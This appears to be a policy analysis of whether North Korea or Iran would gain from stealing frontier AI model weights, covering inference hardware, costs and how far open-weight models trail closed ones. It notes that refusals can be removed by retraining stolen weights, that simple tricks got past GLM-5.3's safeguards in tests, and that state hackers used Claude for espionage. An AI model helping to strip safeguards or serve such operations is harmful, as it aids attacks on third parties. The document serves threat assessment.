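# Why North Korea or Iran might steal the weights of frontier AI models

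## Model weights and the two states in question

A large AI model, such as those behind ChatGPT or Claude, is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that determine how it turns an input (a question, a document, a piece of software) into an output. Developers train the model by feeding it an enormous amount of text and other data and repeatedly adjusting the weights until the outputs get better. They store the finished weights as files, and anyone with the files and suitable computers can run the model. AI companies and security researchers have long worried that these files could be stolen. North Korea and Iran, which both run large hacking operations and have been under sanctions for years, are two of the states that might attempt it. Neither has said that it wants to. Outsiders can only infer what the two states would gain and whether it would justify the effort, and the answers depend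 first on what the files contain.

### Training, inference and access

Training a frontier AI model is expensive, while running the finished model, called inference, is cheap by comparison. A study by the US policy research organization RAND (2024) on how AI companies could protect their weights cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, the pieces of words that a language model processes. (Four tokens make about three words.) At that price, the cost of training GPT-4 would buy more than 15 trillion tokens. Those two models are now old, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model in the hundreds of millions of dollars. This gap between training and inference costs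 is the basic economic reason to steal weights. A thief skips the training and pays only for the compute (chips and computing time) needed for inference.

The developer of a closed model keeps its weights private. Customers send requests to computers run by the developer or a partner and get answers back, so the developer can log the requests, filter them and shut out a user who seems to be planning an attack. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or R1 from the Chinese firm DeepSeek, and run it in private. Closed models are on average more capable, as Bengio and colleagues note, which makes them the ones worth stealing. But North Korea and Iran can also download open-weight models, so a state that wants to use a stolen model gains only what it can do beyond those.

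### What a thief gets

A thief mainly gains a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability of its time, that runs where its developer cannot see it. The thief also escapes most of the safeguards. Input and output filters and account monitoring run on the developer's servers, so they are not stolen with the weights. Developers also train their models to refuse harmful requests, but whoever holds the weights can reverse that by training the model further on harmful examples. Bengio and colleagues describe this as an established weakness of open-weight models and expect stolen models to share it. The developer cannot recall the stolen copy or send it a correction.

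Filtering dangerous material out of the training data is one partial exception, because a thief cannot unlock knowledge that the model never acquired. Bengio and colleagues cite a finding that such filtering resists harmful retraining ten times better than defenses added after training. It may also remove some of the model's useful abilities.

*Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal for government approval of frontier models, describes having a model's weights as "functionally equivalent" to having trained the model. That is about right for using the model but wrong for building the next one. The weights are the product of training data, training code and many decisions about method, and a thief cannot recover any of these from the weights in usable form. Similarly, a compiled program runs without its source code, but someone who has only the compiled program would struggle to write the next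 version. The thief can adapt the stolen copy to new purposes but does not get the developer's later versions, and the copy becomes outdated as better models come out.

A thief also needs the model's architecture, the plan of layers and connections that the weights fit into. This is probably a small obstacle. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights, since many employees have to know it and an engineer can memorize it, and adds that an outsider might work it out from the structure of the weights. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a paper on how the US government might respond to such a theft, quotes RAND's researchers as saying that in some cases, but not all, the weights let a thief use the full model at a tiny fraction of what training cost. A thief with too few chips to run the model would be one exception.

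### North Korea and Iran

The UN Security Council first imposed sanctions on North Korea in 2006, after the country's first nuclear test, and later tightened them until they covered most of its legal exports. The United States has its own sanctions as well. The Reconnaissance General Bureau, the main foreign intelligence agency, runs most of the country's hackers. They spy, as other states' hackers do, but they are unusual in also stealing money on a large scale, mostly in cryptocurrency, to replace income the sanctions have cut off. North Korea also places IT workers in remote jobs abroad under false identities and takes their wages. According to 38 North's *North Korea’s Integration of AI Across Cyber, Economic, and Military Domains*, an analysis from the Stimson Center in Washington, this money pays for ports and other infrastructure as well as weapons. The same analysis cites reports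 that the Bureau is setting up an AI unit, Research Center 227, near the universities that train the country's hackers and AI specialists.

US sanctions on Iran go back to 1979, and UN sanctions over its nuclear program returned in September 2025. Iran's hackers work for the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a military force separate from the regular army, and the Ministry of Intelligence. Most of their work is spying, disruption and influence operations. They target dissidents, neighboring governments and Western officials, and US agencies blamed a group tied to the Guard for breaking into control equipment at American water utilities in 2023. They steal for revenue much less than North Korea's hackers do. Judging by past operations, if either state stole model weights, North Korea's aim would more likely be to make money, directly or indirectly, and Iran's to gather intelligence or cause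 harm.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, and the fighting had killed thousands by mid-June, according to *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz* (Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk, 2026). An interim deal that month soon began to break down, and at the end of August *As U.S. goals shift after 6 months of Iran war* (PBS News, 2026) reported that there was still no apparent way out of the war.

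The war has also made it less clear which sanctions apply to Iran. The June deal waived US-backed sanctions and let Iran sell its oil freely at once, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026). About three weeks later, President Trump declared the ceasefire over but agreed to more talks, according to CNA's *Trump says US agreed to Iran's request to continue talks* (2026), so the waiver does not reliably show what Iran may now buy or sell. Before the war, sanctions and export controls kept North Korea and Iran from openly buying advanced American AI chips, and the leading American developers did not offer their services in either country.

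Both governments deny accusations of hacking. North Korea denied carrying out the 2014 attack on Sony Pictures. Iran denied hacking Donald Trump's presidential campaign in 2024, for which US prosecutors charged three members of its Revolutionary Guard. The denials are weak evidence against a detailed indictment, but most public knowledge of either state's hacking comes from its adversaries and security companies, and outsiders can seldom inspect the underlying intelligence.

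### The public record of theft

As of December 2025, Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed and publicly documented theft of model weights anywhere. The closest case since then was in October 2026 at Fireworks AI, which runs AI models for more than 10,000 business customers. Intruders got in twice. For a limited set of accounts, they reached what the company called "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" (quoted in Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks*, 2026). A Chinese report, 杨's *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (2026), specifies that the incomplete models were unfinished weights.

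This falls well short of a state stealing a frontier model. Investigators blamed a criminal group that was after money, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. 杨 adds that the group wanted credentials so it could resell other people's paid access to language models. It seems to have taken the weights incidentally. They belonged to Fireworks' customers, and at least one affected customer, the software company Notion, had used Fireworks to serve open-weight models.

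Other incidents involved code or model outputs rather than weights. In September 2026, code from the French developer Mistral was offered for sale. Mistral denied a new breach, and *Mistral denies a fresh security breach* (Amir, 2026) notes that the material closely resembled a leak from May. The same month, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies of large-scale distillation of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Distillation means training one model on another's answers, which copies some of the other model's abilities without taking its weights.

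RAND counts one certain case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in early 2023, and within weeks copies were circulating on public file-sharing networks. In January 2024 the chief executive of Mistral confirmed that one of its models had leaked. In such leaks, someone with permission to hold the files passes them on, and they become available to anyone. North Korea and Iran could have downloaded LLaMA for free and without risk, but they would have gained no advantage over anyone else who did the same. The leaks show that copies cannot be recalled, but they are not evidence that a state sought one.

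None of these accounts names North Korea or Iran as the culprit, but this is limited evidence that neither has stolen weights. A state that stole weights for its own use would want to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not notice it or might tell only its government. The absence of public reports naming either state is consistent with no attempts, failed attempts, or an undisclosed success.

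### Inferring a motive

Without a confession or a known case of theft, a motive must be inferred from indirect evidence, some kinds of which are much stronger than others.

Past thefts are the most concrete evidence of what a government is willing to order, what its hackers can do and what they tend to take. 38 North reports that some North Korean IT workers have permission to steal intellectual property from their employers, and that some seek out AI companies. One worker got an interview with an AI-focused organization through a recruiter in Florida, pasted subtitles from the call into a language model and used its replies to answer the technical questions. About 20 other companies showed interest in the same worker that day, all for jobs in AI development. This suggests an interest in AI trade secrets, but AI jobs pay well, and someone who only wanted a salary would apply for the same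 jobs. The account also rests on an investigator's unpublished notes. The record of past thefts includes only those that were detected, and it cannot establish that a state wants weights in particular.

Official policy shows what a government wants, or wants others to think it wants. North Korea's doctrine of self-reliance, *juche*, favors technology that foreigners cannot withhold, and 38 North interprets the country's early AI work in farming, manufacturing and logistics as a way of coping with shortages. Stolen weights would suit that doctrine because no foreign company could switch them off, but so would weights that are free to download. A policy like this therefore doesn't show whether a government would resort to theft.

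Threats need the same caution. Epoch AI's *What does the war in Iran mean for AI?* (2026) describes how, in the first weeks of the war, Iran attacked Oracle and Amazon data centers in the Gulf states and the Revolutionary Guard threatened to destroy Stargate UAE, a giant data center under construction for OpenAI. The Guard evidently regards American computing infrastructure as a target, but the threat has no bearing on whether it would like to own an American model.

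A state's current use of AI shows where it wants something better. North Korean operators use language models for résumés, phishing emails and malicious code, and from the third quarter of 2025 deepfake images and synthetic voices became more common in their work. A stronger model would probably help with much of this, but they already accomplish a lot with cheap tools. 38 North describes North Korea as an opportunist that favors the easiest route, adapting open-source projects with minimal changes and buying stolen passwords instead of collecting its own. An actor with those habits would download an open-weight model well before trying to break into a frontier developer.

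Cost-benefit analysis is the one method that deals with weights directly, since an analyst can estimate what a theft would take and how useful the model would be even if nobody has ever tried to steal one. It describes what a calculating and well-informed government would do. Officials in Pyongyang or Tehran may overrate or underrate AI, or care more about their own agency's standing than about the country's net gain, and a government at war may accept bad odds for revenge. Estimates of both the difficulty and the benefit are also rough. RAND grades attackers on a five-step scale of resources, its operational capacity levels, and placing either state on it takes judgment. The benefit depends on hardware, because a government that cannot run the model can only sell the files for money or publish them to do damage.

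## What hardware and people it takes to run a stolen model

To run a stolen model, North Korea or Iran would need enough AI chips to hold the whole model before it could produce a single token, and neither country has many. Getting those chips is the difficult part for a state under sanctions. In 2024 RAND saw compute as much less of an obstacle. It listed only two things a thief needs besides the weights, the compute for inference and the model's architecture, and called misuse of a stolen model "eminently feasible". RAND estimated that inference costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, but that figure assumes that somebody already has the servers and keeps them busy.

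### The memory a model needs

To run a model at a useful speed, the operator keeps all of its weights in the fast memory attached to the AI chips. The amount of memory follows from a simple sum:

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter + working memory

The parameters are the individual numbers that make up the weights. Working memory mostly holds the model's record of the text it is processing, so the amount needed grows with the length of the text and the number of requests the model handles at once.

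Developers of closed models do not publish the models' sizes, so this example assumes a model with 2 trillion parameters. At one byte each, the weights take up 2 terabytes. Nvidia's H200, a common AI chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the weights alone need 15 chips. The chips usually come in servers of eight. Two servers have 2,256 gigabytes, which leaves about 250 for working memory. A third server would make room for longer documents and more users.

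Engineers can often store parameters in four bits (half a byte) with little loss of quality. In theory this shrinks the hypothetical model to 1 terabyte, which fits on eight chips. Real models shrink a little less, because developers keep some parts at higher precision. Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.78 trillion parameters and takes up 1.56 terabytes, according to the chipmaker AMD (2026). At that ratio of 0.56 bytes per parameter, the hypothetical model would take up 1.12 terabytes and almost exactly fill one server, so a thief would probably want two. Another Chinese open-weight model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, has 1.6 trillion parameters and takes up about 960 gigabytes, according to *DeepSeek V4 Pro*, a guide from vLLM, a project that makes software for running models.

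| Model | Parameters | Size of weights | 141 GB chips needed for weights alone | Eight-chip servers in practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 0.96 TB | 7 | 1 or 2 |
| Hypothetical model, mostly four-bit | 2 trillion | 1.12 TB | 8 | 2 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.78 trillion | 1.56 TB | 12 | 2 |
| Hypothetical model, one byte each | 2 trillion | 2 TB | 15 | 2 or 3 |

Chips with more memory reduce the number of servers needed to run a model. AMD ran Kimi K3 on one server with eight chips, each with about 288 gigabytes of memory. The weights took up about 205 gigabytes per chip, and AMD estimated that the working memory for a million-token text would add about 15.

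Kimi K3 uses only about 4 percent of its parameters for each token. This reduces the computation required but not the memory, because the next token may need a different 4 percent, so the whole model has to stay loaded.

A leading closed model could be much larger than 2 trillion parameters. At Kimi K3's ratio of storage size to parameters, a 10-trillion-parameter model would take up 5.6 terabytes and need about six servers with 141-gigabyte chips, or three with the larger-memory chips. So even if the true size is five times the 2 trillion guess, a thief would still need a few servers rather than a data center.

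### Speed and price

A model that fits in memory may still run too slowly to be useful. *Pushing the Limits of Serving DeepSeek‑V4‑Pro* (LMSYS, 2026) gives the best evidence that modest hardware is fast enough. It describes how engineers at the Chinese company Ant Group ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro on the H20, a chip that Nvidia designed to satisfy American export rules for China and that has much less computing power than Nvidia's H200. One server with eight 141-gigabyte H20s generated 183 to 271 tokens per second for a single user, or roughly 140 to 200 words per second.

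With short inputs, two servers working together produced about 9,300 tokens per second across 256 simultaneous requests. With inputs of about 256,000 tokens, the length of two novels, they handled 128 requests at once at about 43 tokens per second each. These figures cover only writing the output, and Ant used other servers to read the input. Even so, the hardware for one copy of a model of this size can serve more than a hundred users or AI agents (programs in which a model carries out a many-step task by itself) at once.

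The hardware is not very expensive by a government's standards. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Prices* (2026) cites an estimate of $320,000 to $420,000 for an eight-chip H200 server, so two would cost $640,000 to $840,000.

Buyers under sanctions pay more for hardware. The clearest evidence comes from China's black market, where Nvidia's newer B300 chips are sold despite an American ban. In April 2026 a server with eight B300s cost about $550,000 in the United States and $1 million in China (The Standard, *Prices of Nvidia's B300 server at US$1 million in China*). By early November the Chinese price had reached $2.8 million (Downing, 2026, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*). Later that month sellers in Shenzhen were asking up to $3.4 million, five to six times the American price (Ferreira, 2026, *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale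 in China*). One such server has about 2.3 terabytes of memory, enough to hold the hypothetical model at one byte per parameter. Even at these prices, a private copy would therefore cost a few million dollars, plus the smugglers' fees.

Older chips are cheaper. Servers built on the A100, which Nvidia launched in 2020, sell in China for up to 600,000 yuan (roughly $80,000), according to Tom's Hardware's *Five-year-old Nvidia A100 servers triple in price in China*. Two of these servers could hold the four-bit version of the hypothetical model if they have the 80-gigabyte version of the chip, though the model would run slowly.

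Slower chips also cost more per token. *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison*, from SemiAnalysis, a research company that tests AI hardware, compares the B300 with the H200 when each user gets about 100 tokens per second. The B300 processed about 4,000 tokens per second per chip and the H200 only 70. At normal rental rates, a million tokens, counting both those the model reads and those it writes, cost $0.16 on the B300 and $4.85 on the H200. The H200 cost is close to RAND's 2024 estimate and the B300 cost is about 30 times lower, so a state that can only get older chips would miss most of that improvement. Software not yet tuned for the H200 may explain part of the difference, since Ant got good speeds from the weaker H20, though with a smaller model.

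### One copy, thousands of agents, or a successor

The hardware a state needs depends on what it wants to do with the model. At the smallest useful scale, it would run one copy for a small team, such as a hacking unit or a weapons laboratory. This takes one to three servers for a model of about 2 trillion parameters. The team could also do some retraining on the same hardware or a little more, for example to remove the model's refusals, because adjusting a finished model takes a tiny fraction of the computing needed to train a new one.

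Running thousands of agents at once would take far more hardware. On Ant's figures, each server can generate the output for 64 agents working with long inputs, so 5,000 agents would need about 78 servers. If reading the input takes as many again, the total would be about 160 servers and 1,250 chips. They would cost $50 million to $70 million at American H200 prices, or $250 million to $400 million at five or six times those prices. These numbers are rough. The time agents spend waiting for other programs would reduce the number of servers needed, and a larger model would increase it.

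Training a successor would take far more computing power than running the stolen model. RAND cites an estimate that training GPT-4 took thousands of GPU-years, meaning the work of thousands of chips for a year. On 16 chips, a job of 3,000 GPU-years would last almost 190 years, or about 60 if the chips were three times as fast as the originals. Frontier models newer than GPT-4, which dates from 2023, take far more. The thief would also lack the developer's training data and code, so a state that stole weights to catch up with American developers would still lack most of what it needed.

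The objection that North Korea and Iran lack the chips is right about building the next model and partly right about using a stolen one on a large scale, but it is much weaker when applied to running a single private copy.

### Ord's argument about the cost of inference

The philosopher Toby Ord makes a subtler version of the objection in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). He started from reports that extra compute for pretraining, the long first stage of training, had begun to bring only modest gains. Developers were getting larger gains by letting a finished model reason for longer before answering. This moves costs from training, which the thief skips, to running the model (inference), which the thief has to pay for.

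Ord imagines that training stays at about the level of GPT-4 while the inference compute used on each task grows a hundredfold. Stealing the weights would then save the thief only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which was falling by about a factor of four each year. A thief that wanted to use the model as widely as companies use leading models today would spend much more on inference than it had saved on training.

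As a rule of thumb, Ord estimates in the same paper that a tenfold increase in inference improves a model about as much as a fivefold increase in pretraining, so a hundredfold increase in inference would match about a 25-fold increase in pretraining. A thief with too few chips for the extra inference would have the same weights as the developer but might get the performance of a much weaker model.

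Part of this prediction fits the models of 2026. Kimi K3 always reasons before it answers and uses its highest level of effort by default, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3*. The assumption that training would level off fits less well. DeepSeek's largest model grew from 671 billion parameters to 1.6 trillion between its third and fourth generations, and Moonshot's grew from 1 trillion to 2.8 trillion. Larger models generally take more training, though the number of parameters is only a rough guide to how much. The weights a thief would get in 2026 therefore probably cost more to train than those in Ord's example.

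Ord's conclusion also depends on how widely the thief uses the model. Ant's two servers could generate about 800 million tokens per day. If a difficult job took 10 million tokens, they could finish about 80 a day, not counting the work of processing inputs. One server handling a single request at a time could finish about two a day. That would be enough for an intelligence agency that wanted a few valuable results each week. As Ord points out, users can also use a thousand times the normal amount of inference on a hard problem and very little on easy ones, so a thief could save its chips for the problems that matter most.

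Ord's argument is strongest against a plan to give a stolen model to a whole civil service or to run thousands of agents, and it applies more to North Korea and Iran than to a richer thief with newer chips. It gives a state little reason to prefer downloading an open-weight model to stealing a frontier one, because the state would have to pay for inference either way.

### Electricity and engineers

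A small deployment needs little electricity. An eight-chip server draws roughly 10 to 15 kilowatts, so three servers and their cooling need about as much power as a few dozen homes, which a diesel generator could supply. The 160 servers in the larger example would need 2 megawatts or more, about the demand of a medium-sized factory. North Korea has chronic power shortages and Iran has had repeated blackouts, but either government could give a site of that size priority. By contrast, a frontier training run can draw 100 megawatts or more in one place.

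Ord notes that inference is also much easier to spread over several sites than training is. This would matter to Iran, whose large computing centers are targets in a war. A few servers could sit in the basement of an ordinary building.

Running a stolen model takes engineers, who are harder to replace than electricity. When a company releases an open-weight model, it publishes the architecture, and chip and software makers prepare instructions for running it. Someone who stole the weights of a closed model would have to obtain or reconstruct the architecture and write matching software without the developer's help.

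Good engineers can make a model run much faster on the same chips. According to SemiAnalysis' *MI355X DeepSeek-V4-Pro on SGLang* (2026), the first working version of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on AMD chips, a day after the model's release, produced 20 tokens per second per chip. Twenty-five days later, after 31 sets of software improvements, it produced 2,256. The cloud company Lambda got only 298 output tokens per second from Kimi K3 on two servers of B200 chips, while Ant got about 9,300 from DeepSeek-V4-Pro on two servers of much weaker chips. This comparison exaggerates the effect of tuning, because Kimi K3 is a larger model and Lambda's servers also had to read the input, but most of the gap is probably still due to software.

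I estimate that a thief would need ten to thirty good engineers to run one copy, rather than hundreds of specialists, although nobody has published an estimate for a stolen model. Ant's write-up thanks 16 of the company's people by name, and much of their work built on free software. A thief could also accept a slow system, since a small team may not mind waiting an hour for an answer. AI can also do part of the job. Moonshot advertises that Kimi K3 can optimize the low-level code that runs on AI chips.

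### North Korea's chips

Public evidence about North Korea's computing comes mostly from its scientists' own papers. South Korea's state-funded Institute for National Security Strategy reviewed recent North Korean work on facial recognition, speech, and tracking people in video, and Patrick's *North Korea weaponizes banned Nvidia GPUs in push to steal more crypto* summarizes the review. Some of the studies used an Nvidia gaming card that American rules forbid anyone to export to North Korea, and much of the research aimed to get good results from limited computing power. The card was probably the GeForce RTX 2070, a 2018 model with 8 gigabytes of memory. Patrick calls it the RTX 2700, but Nvidia has no known product of that name.

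Holding just the four-bit version of the hypothetical model would take 140 such cards, and the slow connections between them would make the model nearly unusable. If these cards were the best that North Korea had, the objection about chips would be correct. But hackers, unlike academics, don't publish their work, so Research Center 227 or another part of the Reconnaissance General Bureau could have better equipment that no paper mentions. The hacking group Kimsuky reportedly runs language models on its own machines.

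The gaming cards show that banned Nvidia products reach the country. The most plausible route for larger chips runs through China, where North Korea already has traders, IT workers and front companies, and where Ferreira found B300 servers openly on sale. Spending a few million dollars on such servers would use only a small part of the cryptocurrency that North Korea's hackers steal. No public report documents North Korea buying one, so this route is an inference from its funds and its presence in China. The South Korean institute also thinks cooperation with China and Russia could speed up North Korea's practical use of AI.

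North Korea could therefore probably run one private copy, even if it does not have the servers today. It could perhaps also pay to run thousands of agents, but it would have to smuggle in more than a thousand chips, replace those that failed without the manufacturer's help, and compete with Chinese companies for scarce supply. It could not train a successor to the stolen model.

### Iran's chips and its national AI platform

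Iran has built its computing more openly. Its best-known facilities are the Simorgh supercomputer at Amirkabir University of Technology (opened in 2021) and a national data center near Tehran (opened in 2020). Officials present both as proof of independence from foreign technology. *Artificial Intelligence in Iran* (Atwood, 2025) argues that both depend on hardware that Iran often has to smuggle in, and cites reports of American chips inside Simorgh. Neither facility was designed to run a frontier language model, but they show that Iran had working supply routes before the war.

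In early 2025 the Iranian government set aside $115.6 million for AI research and development, $100 million of it as loans, according to bne IntelliNews' *Iran launches AI bid to close massive tech gap* (2025). At the top Shenzhen price, this would buy 34 B300 servers. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science, also promised a national "GPU farm", a shared center of AI chips. He said Iran had already bought the equipment and would have all the chips running by late September, apparently of 2025, according to Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September*. The announcement didn't include the number or type of chips, so it is impossible to tell whether the farm could hold a frontier model.

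The chips were meant to support a national AI platform, which Iran developed with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and unveiled as a prototype in March 2025. The platform combined AI chips, language models and tools for industry. Officials wanted it to work during internet disruptions and planned a full release for March 2026, according to Iran International (2025). To use a stolen model domestically, a government would need its own servers and software that lets many people share them, and this platform comes close to that.

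The war began just before the planned release. On 6 April 2026 an airstrike hit Sharif's computing center, which supported the platform, according to The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026). In an open letter, the president of Sharif University of Technology (2026) blamed the United States and Israel and wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data. Arab Times' *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems* (2026) reported that a professor at the university told the Associated Press all its web services were down. Nobody has published a count of the chips Iran lost, and the platform may also have used chips elsewhere.

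The damage went beyond one university. A deputy communications minister put direct losses in the information technology sector at $335 million, according to Iran Daily's *US-Israeli war inflicts ‘$335m direct damage’ on IT sector*. That is almost three times Iran's 2025 AI budget, and rebuilding competes with many other needs.

Sharif's president promised to rebuild, and the university's staff have returned to AI work. In late November it opened a center that will use AI to reduce energy waste in industry, according to the Iranian state media report *Sharif University launches energy AI center to boost industrial efficiency* (Press TV, 2026). The opening is better evidence that the university still has expertise than that it has new servers. Iran has plenty of AI expertise. About 100 people built the national platform, according to the Iranian government page *Iran launches national AI platform,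 smart pathway* (CISTC), and Atwood cites an index that ranks the country thirteenth in the world for AI research. Publishing research is different from running a large model efficiently, but a country with so many researchers can probably find a few dozen people who could learn to do it.

Iran could probably run one copy of a stolen model on chips that survived the 2026 war or on a few smuggled servers. It is doubtful that Iran could run thousands of agents, because they would need large computing centers, which the war showed to be exposed to attack. Iran could not train a frontier model before the war and is even less able to now.

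### Servers abroad

A state that cannot import enough chips could rent them in another country through a front company, and North Korea's IT workers already have practice passing as foreigners. Renting also means the state doesn't have to smuggle, power or repair the chips. H200s rent for $4.59 per chip per hour, or about $10 from the largest cloud companies, according to Jarvislabs' *NVIDIA H200 GPU Price (October 2026)* (2026). At those rates, 16 chips would cost about $640,000 to $1.4 million a year.

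Renting has become harder, though. By April 2026 a surge in demand had raised rental prices for the older H100 by 40 percent, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*. Downing reports that in November Nvidia began to restrict how much capacity its overseas cloud partners can rent to Chinese customers. Although the restriction targets Chinese customers, it gives cloud companies a reason to check more closely who their customers are, and it would apply to a North Korean or Iranian front company posing as a Chinese business.

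Iran's internet blackout, which had entered its third month by late May, is a smaller obstacle than it seems. *Iran Is Aiming To Use Chinese Technology To Permanently Throttle Internet Access* (2026) describes a plan to keep access for selected users, presumably including state hackers.

The larger drawback of renting a server is losing much of the privacy that makes weights worth stealing. The cloud company can identify the account, keep records and shut the machine down, and investigators looking for the weights could ask the company for help. Hijacking servers carries a similar risk, since a model that occupies 16 expensive chips is hard to hide from the servers' owner. Servers in China or Russia could be safer, but whoever ran them could copy the weights.

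## What stolen weights add to AI available without theft

A state with the chips to run a stolen model could use the same chips to run a model it downloaded for free. Weights are therefore worth stealing only for what they let the state do that it could not do with AI it can already get. This added value can be small even when the stolen model is extremely capable. Suppose a stolen model finds a flaw in a bank's software in an hour. If a free model would have found it in a day, the theft has saved the state 23 hours. If the free model would never have found it, the value of the theft includes everything the state gains by exploiting the flaw.

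Besides downloading open-weight models, North Korea and Iran can use commercial services through false or hijacked accounts, or ask a friendly state for help.

### How far behind the free models are

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the lead of closed models in days. He took an open-weight model's score on a broad index of AI ability, found the first publicly available closed model to score as high, and counted the days since its release. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the top model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368. The gap was 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until someone publishes a better open-weight model.

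Other estimates use different tests. *Open-weight models* collects Epoch AI's measurements, most based on its index of general ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compares the length of the tasks that models can complete. Two estimates cover only hacking: Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis, and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI).

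| Estimate | Ability compared | Lead of closed models |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka, December 2026 | General | 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General, average since January | 4 months |
| Mozilla, September 2026 | Long tasks | 4.4 months |
| AISI, mid-2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

A lead of four months is noticeable but not enormous. Epoch AI equates it to 8 points on its index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lead shows no clear trend. Epoch AI's estimate for general ability rose from three months in October 2025 to four by May, while AISI's estimate for hacking fell from the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025.

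The free models seem to be furthest behind when they have to work alone for a long time. AISI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, a 32-step job that would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got only as far as a closed model that was almost seven months older. AISI considers the second result weaker evidence because it used few such networks and none had defenders trying to stop the attack.

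An open-weight model may also be less useful than a closed model with the same score. Epoch AI gave six leading models 11 tasks from its own work, such as designing graphics and building data tools. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, closed models did best on the well-defined tasks, while open-weight models struggled even with those. Closed models' real lead may therefore be somewhat longer than the one shown in the table.

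### How the added value fades

A stolen copy keeps working as well as it did on the day of the theft, but its added value shrinks as free models improve. The time a thief has to benefit is:

useful lead = date when a free model matches the stolen one − date when the stolen copy starts working

Suppose a state stole Claude Fable 5.2 in early December 2026, about a month after its release, and needed another month to get it running. The timeline below assumes that open-weight models match it in general ability after four months and in hacking after six to seven.

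| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early November 2026 | Anthropic releases the model |
| Early December 2026 | The thief copies the weights |
| Early January 2027 | The thief's copy starts working |
| Early March 2027 | A free model matches it in general ability |
| Early May to early June 2027 | A free model matches it in hacking |

A stolen model would stay ahead of open-weight models for about two months in general work and four or five months in hacking. If reconstructing the architecture and writing the software took three months, the general advantage would be gone before the copy worked. These estimates are uncertain, since Raschka finds that major open-weight models were anywhere from two to six months behind the frontier when they came out. To stay ahead of open-weight models permanently, a state would have to steal a new model two or three times a year.

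The timeline also holds only if companies keep publishing strong models. Mozilla reports that the US government debated a ban on open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Z.ai held back the weights of its next model, GLM-5.3, for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). If Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, stolen weights would keep their added value much longer.

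GLM-5.3 is an example of this fading. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it called the first model able to build sophisticated exploits (programs that take advantage of flaws in other software) from start to finish by itself. About five months later, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that GLM-5.3 had strong abilities of the same kind. In their simulated tests, simple tricks got past its safeguards 64 to 100 percent of the time. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, but Z.ai's own delay suggests that it also took the model's hacking ability seriously.

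Other tests put GLM-5.3 a little below Mythos Preview. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scores 160, compared with 162 for GPT-5.5 and 165 for Mythos Preview, both from April. By October the best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of these scores come from only a few tests. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 simulated multi-stage attacks at least once in tests by the security company Irregular, the best result Irregular has recorded for an open model.

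If North Korea had stolen Mythos Preview in April, it would have been ahead of free models for five months or slightly more, minus the time needed to set it up. Even that lead could have been very valuable. Anthropic gave the model first to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. North Korea could have used its copy to find many of the same flaws before anyone fixed them. It would have kept any documents or cryptocurrency it stole in those months, even after free models caught up. A short lead is therefore most valuable to a state that has targets ready and can act quickly.

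### Commercial accounts

With a false or hijacked account on a commercial service, a state can use a closed model without its own chips or engineers, and the developer supplies each new version. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) shows how much hackers can do with such access. An espionage group that Anthropic links to Russia used Claude to automate most of its work, from writing malware to sorting stolen data, and planned or carried out attacks on more than 20 organizations. In a separate case, criminals stole a company's API key, a code that lets software use a paid service at the owner's expense, and used it for about three weeks to attack others.

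Anthropic shut down these operations and shared what it learned with the authorities where it judged that appropriate. A state that loses an account can open another, so the loss is only a nuisance. The records of its requests to the model are a bigger problem, because they can reveal an agency's targets and methods. Anthropic published the Russian operator's online handle, the kinds of organizations the group targeted and the names of its malware.

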